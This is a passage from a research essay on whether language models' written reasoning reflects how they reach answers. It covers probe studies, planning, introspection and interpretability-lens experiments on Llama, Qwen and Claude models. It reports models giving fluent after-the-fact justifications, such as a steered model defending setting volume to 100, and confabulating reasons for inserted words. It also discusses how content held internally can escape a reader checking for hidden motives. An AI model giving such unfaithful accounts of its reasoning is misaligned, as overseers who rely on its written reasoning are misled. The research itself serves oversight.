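When a model can answer without reasoning, its chain of thought is better read as an argument for the answer than as an account of how the model found it. The argument may be sound, and the model may partly depend on it, but its fluency is no evidence that the model reached the answer that way. In the steered responses, a model can justify setting the volume to 100 in the same style it uses to justify a sensible decision. Someone who checks such text for hidden motives could miss what led the model to its answer.

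On hard questions, the written steps are more informative because the answer depends on them, but a reader still can't tell from the wording where the answer became stable. Boppana and colleagues found that signs of doubt, such as backtracking or sudden insights, occur almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifts substantially, but their results were inconsistent on whether the two happen at the same moment. Scalena and colleagues found that models often keep hedging and rechecking after the boundary, with little effect on the answer. "Wait" may therefore indicate that the question was hard for the model without marking where its answer changed.

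A simple first check is to ask the model for its answer without reasoning. If that answer regularly differs from the one it gives after reasoning, the reasoning affects the answer. If the answers agree, the next check is to insert an error into one of the steps. A model that still gives its original answer did not need that step, but if its answer changes to follow the error, it is at least using what it wrote. On the anachronism questions, the models rarely needed their reasoning, but they usually followed it when Cox and colleagues made it wrong.

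## What is still being computed while the words are being written?

A model that follows an error in its own written steps must be reading those steps, so some of its computation happens after it starts writing. That computation could revise the plan for the rest of the text, keep unwritten content in the hidden states, or compare the words already written with what the model was about to write. If a probe's accuracy or a forced answer changes partway through a response, we can't tell from that change alone which of these is happening.

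### Why a random draw can settle the content

When a program draws tokens at random, the outcome depends on a random number that comes from outside the model, so no hidden state can contain it in advance. Suppose a prompt leads a model to write about a fox in 60% of runs and a cat in 40%. The states before the first word are the same in every run, and even a perfect probe could predict the animal only 60% of the time. If A stands for those states and c for the animal, the uncertainty that remains is

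H(c | A) = −Σ P(c | A) · ln P(c | A)

which is 0.67 nats in this example. Whenever this quantity is above zero, the model cannot have fixed c before it began to write.

A draw can also settle a word that it doesn't name. In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of its lines end in "rabbit", and that "like" follows "His hunger was" in 80% of those lines but in only 10% of the lines that end in "habit". Once the program draws "like", the probability of "rabbit" is

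(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95

If the model draws a different word, the probability falls to 0.34. The ending is then nearly settled, although the model has not written it yet.

A model can settle on an ending late without much further computation. If it already represents both endings at the line break, later passes only have to select the one that fits the sampled word. They have more to compute when the sampled word fits neither.

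In chat, the random draw of each token usually decides little. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's next-token predictions. The median was 0.02 nats when the model wrote its own replies and 1.74 nats when it read web text. With only two candidate tokens, 0.02 nats would mean that one had a probability of about 99.7%.

They also found that models with post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) narrow down the topic of an open-ended reply before the first token, while models without it do not. When the researchers began the reply with a different topic, the model's later predictions became less certain. A conflict with a stored topic would cause this, but unexpected text can do so without any plan. Even without post-training, Llama-3.1-70B's predictions became more certain over the course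 of a text when the program favoured probable tokens, and less certain when it often drew improbable ones.

### How a model's own output can shift its plan

A plan might also change without any random draws. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe planning as Bayesian inference over whole responses. If s is a possible response and I is the text so far, then for a given kind of task

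P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

The prior P(s) is the model's general preference for some responses over others. The likelihood P(I | s) measures how well the text so far fits a response. Yan and colleagues argue that prompts written by people differ slightly from the language a model produces itself, so at the start many responses seem to fit and the prior strongly influences the plan. As the model adds its own words, the likelihood favors fewer responses, and the plan moves toward what the person asked for and eventually settles. If so, an early state would predict later words poorly even if the model had a plan at every step.

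In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct guessed the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 heights, and each list started from a different value between 151 and 220 centimetres. The models always wrote the most probable token, so random sampling could not have caused any shift. The researchers then used linear regression to predict later heights from the models' hidden states.

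The predictions became much worse the further ahead they reached. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, the third height ahead, they improved as the list grew longer, and the share of variance they explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. Yan and colleagues say this matches the pattern predicted for a plan that shifts and then converges.

Repetition could produce the same pattern. Models that always choose the most probable token often fall into loops, and a list that loops can be predicted without any plan, as 0, 2, 4, 6 can. The researchers chose independent guesses to reduce this problem, but they don't report whether the lists repeated. The regressions also don't track a planned number from one state to the next, so they can't show whether a model revises it.

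The second experiment tested whether models start with a bias and then correct it. The researchers drew 64 numbers from a normal distribution and asked the same two models to continue the list with 64 more. They then showed each model only its own 64 numbers and asked it to continue again. They repeated this 100 times for each of seven means. The table gives the average of the first number the model wrote.

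| True mean | Llama, after real samples | Llama, after its own numbers | Qwen, after real samples | Qwen, after its own numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.70 | 49.24 | 49.23 | 50.50 |
| 30 | 29.41 | 33.68 | 27.10 | 28.98 |
| 10 | −1.91 | 9.39 | 8.51 | 10.21 |
| 0 | −9.63 | −2.71 | −4.35 | −3.24 |
| −10 | −14.53 | −14.28 | −14.26 | −13.04 |
| −30 | −31.84 | −34.29 | −29.52 | −29.12 |
| −50 | −47.67 | −49.84 | −50.86 | −50.37 |

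After real samples, the first number differed reliably from the true mean in six of the seven conditions for Llama and four for Qwen. After the model's own numbers, it did so in four conditions for Llama and two for Qwen. Later numbers in the first continuation moved back toward the true mean, sometimes after overshooting it.

The benefit of self-written context is less clear in a direct comparison of the two continuations. Llama's first number moved reliably closer to the true mean in three conditions (50, 10 and 0) and reliably further away in two (30 and −30). None of Qwen's changes were reliable. The true mean is also an imperfect standard for the second continuation, because the model saw only its own numbers, whose average may have differed from the true mean.

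Yan and colleagues infer from the quick correction that the models had the right sequence available from the start. But they measured only the output in this experiment, and a model could correct itself by rereading the 64 examples and its own poor first number, without having planned anything. They also acknowledge that free text may behave differently from lists of numbers.

### Content that a model holds but does not write

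A model can represent something unrelated to the sentence it is writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second condition, Lindsey asked them not to think about the word.

To detect the word, Lindsey recorded each model's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. The difference is a direction that represents aquariums. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden states at the words of the sentence, so the result is how strongly aquariums are represented, not a success rate.

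All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and more strongly than a baseline of unrelated words. In most of them, the representation stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to think about the word. In Opus 4.1, it faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the text. In the Claude 3 models, some of it remained in the final layer.

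Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction. Only mentioning the word, as in "I often think about aquariums", had a much weaker effect or none. But the word is in the prompt, and Lindsey notes that some attention heads may carry it to every later position. An instruction to think about the word could make those heads attend to it more, without any further computation.

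A result that the prompt doesn't contain is harder to explain in this way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. They read its hidden states with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates which words a state tends to make the model write, either now or later. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the effect of a small change in the hidden state at position t on the final-layer state at the same or a later position t′:

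J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ, t</sub>

The average covers 1,000 prompts. The lens multiplies a hidden state by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applies the model's output step, which gives a ranking of words.

In the middle of "crookedly", the top-ranked words changed from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, they were replaced by "edly", the token the model was about to write. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon" at the same position.

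Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with many categories and calculations. They counted a trial as a success if the target ranked first in any layer at any position of the copied text. Even by this generous criterion, trials almost never succeeded without an instruction about the target. With an instruction to think about it, a substantial share succeeded, and larger models tended to do better. An instruction to ignore the target produced fewer successes, though still more than no instruction.

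Content a model is holding for later can also affect the words that come before it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens already showed "fight" as the next line began, and Sonnet 4.5 ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the ending became "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. In contrast, when the model thought about citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the sentence stayed the same.

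### Checking a word against an earlier state

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that frontier models detect more often than chance when someone else has written part of their reply, but warns that they may rely on style, formatting or whether the inserted text succeeds at the task. A model could use any of these cues without consulting an earlier intention.

Lindsey tested whether a model's earlier internal states affect how it later accounts for its answer. The model read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

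Lindsey then ran the conversation again and added the direction for "bread" to the hidden states at the original sentence, before the inserted answer. Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intentional and invented a reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the share in which the model disowned the word fell significantly when Lindsey added the direction in layers slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

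The effect is unlikely to come from a general disturbance to the model. Adding the direction for a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the direction for "bread" at the later question, which asked whether the model had meant the inserted answer. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the change had not simply overwritten the text.

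The judgment therefore depends on states from before the inserted word, but these need not contain a chosen answer. Lindsey changed the states at the sentence, and a model that recomputes its answer afterward could use those same altered states. It would then judge "bread" to be a natural answer even if it had stored no intention. A sharper test would change only the position that predicts the answer, in layers too high to alter what the model reads from the sentence. Researchers could also run the reverse test by removing the stored prediction of a word the model really chose. If the model relies on that prediction, it should then report that the word was unintended.

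Models may make this comparison only when someone asks. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that explicit reports of inserted text depend on a mechanism that operates just before the report. They also found a mechanism that operates during ordinary writing and tracks how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's own earlier prediction. Changing this signal changes how certain the next prediction is. This second mechanism continually checks the text, but it compares each token with a prediction for that token, not with a plan for the whole reply.

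A model can also register a conflict without correcting the text. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer with the option it had previously rejected, for example in a choice between animal welfare and cheap food. Right after the inserted choice, the lens gave unusual weight to "BUT". The model still argued for the inserted option in 88% of cases and ended its reply in 11%. When the inserted statement was factually wrong or attributed an implausible preference to a third person, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. "BUT" may reflect an objection, or only a way of starting the next sentence that the model was inclined to use but didn't.

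### Stored, copied or computed again

When "seven" is readable in the middle of "crookedly", the model has either calculated the number at that position or copied it from an earlier one. The order in which "nine" and "seven" appear across the layers suggests calculation, but copying could preserve that order, because each layer reads the states that the layer below produced at earlier positions.

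A researcher could separate the two by changing what later positions can read once the copied sentence is under way:

| Change for later positions only | If the model copies a stored result | If it calculates again |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the expression 3² − 2 | "Seven" stays | "Seven" disappears |
| Let them read 4² − 2 instead | "Seven" stays | "Fourteen" appears |
| Block attention to positions that already contain "seven" | "Seven" disappears | "Seven" stays |

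She would first have to find out where the result is stored, because the last tokens of the expression may already contain it. The model could also do both, storing "nine" but subtracting 2 again at each word.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of copying in general. They identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that are best suited to passing on what the lens reads. In the layers where switching these heads off had the largest effect, only 67% of the 25 top-ranked words at a position remained in the ranking, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so the heads mainly carry content that the model is not about to write.

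Another way to test whether a model is copying a finished result or still calculating is to give it a second task. Copying should take little capacity, but a calculation should suffer if the model has other work to do at the same position. Sonnet 4.5 could hold two concepts at once while it copied a sentence, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic when it also had to hold an unrelated concept. That would be hard to explain if the model had finished the arithmetic before it began to write, though the instruction to hold the concept may have disturbed the calculation while the model was still reading the prompt.
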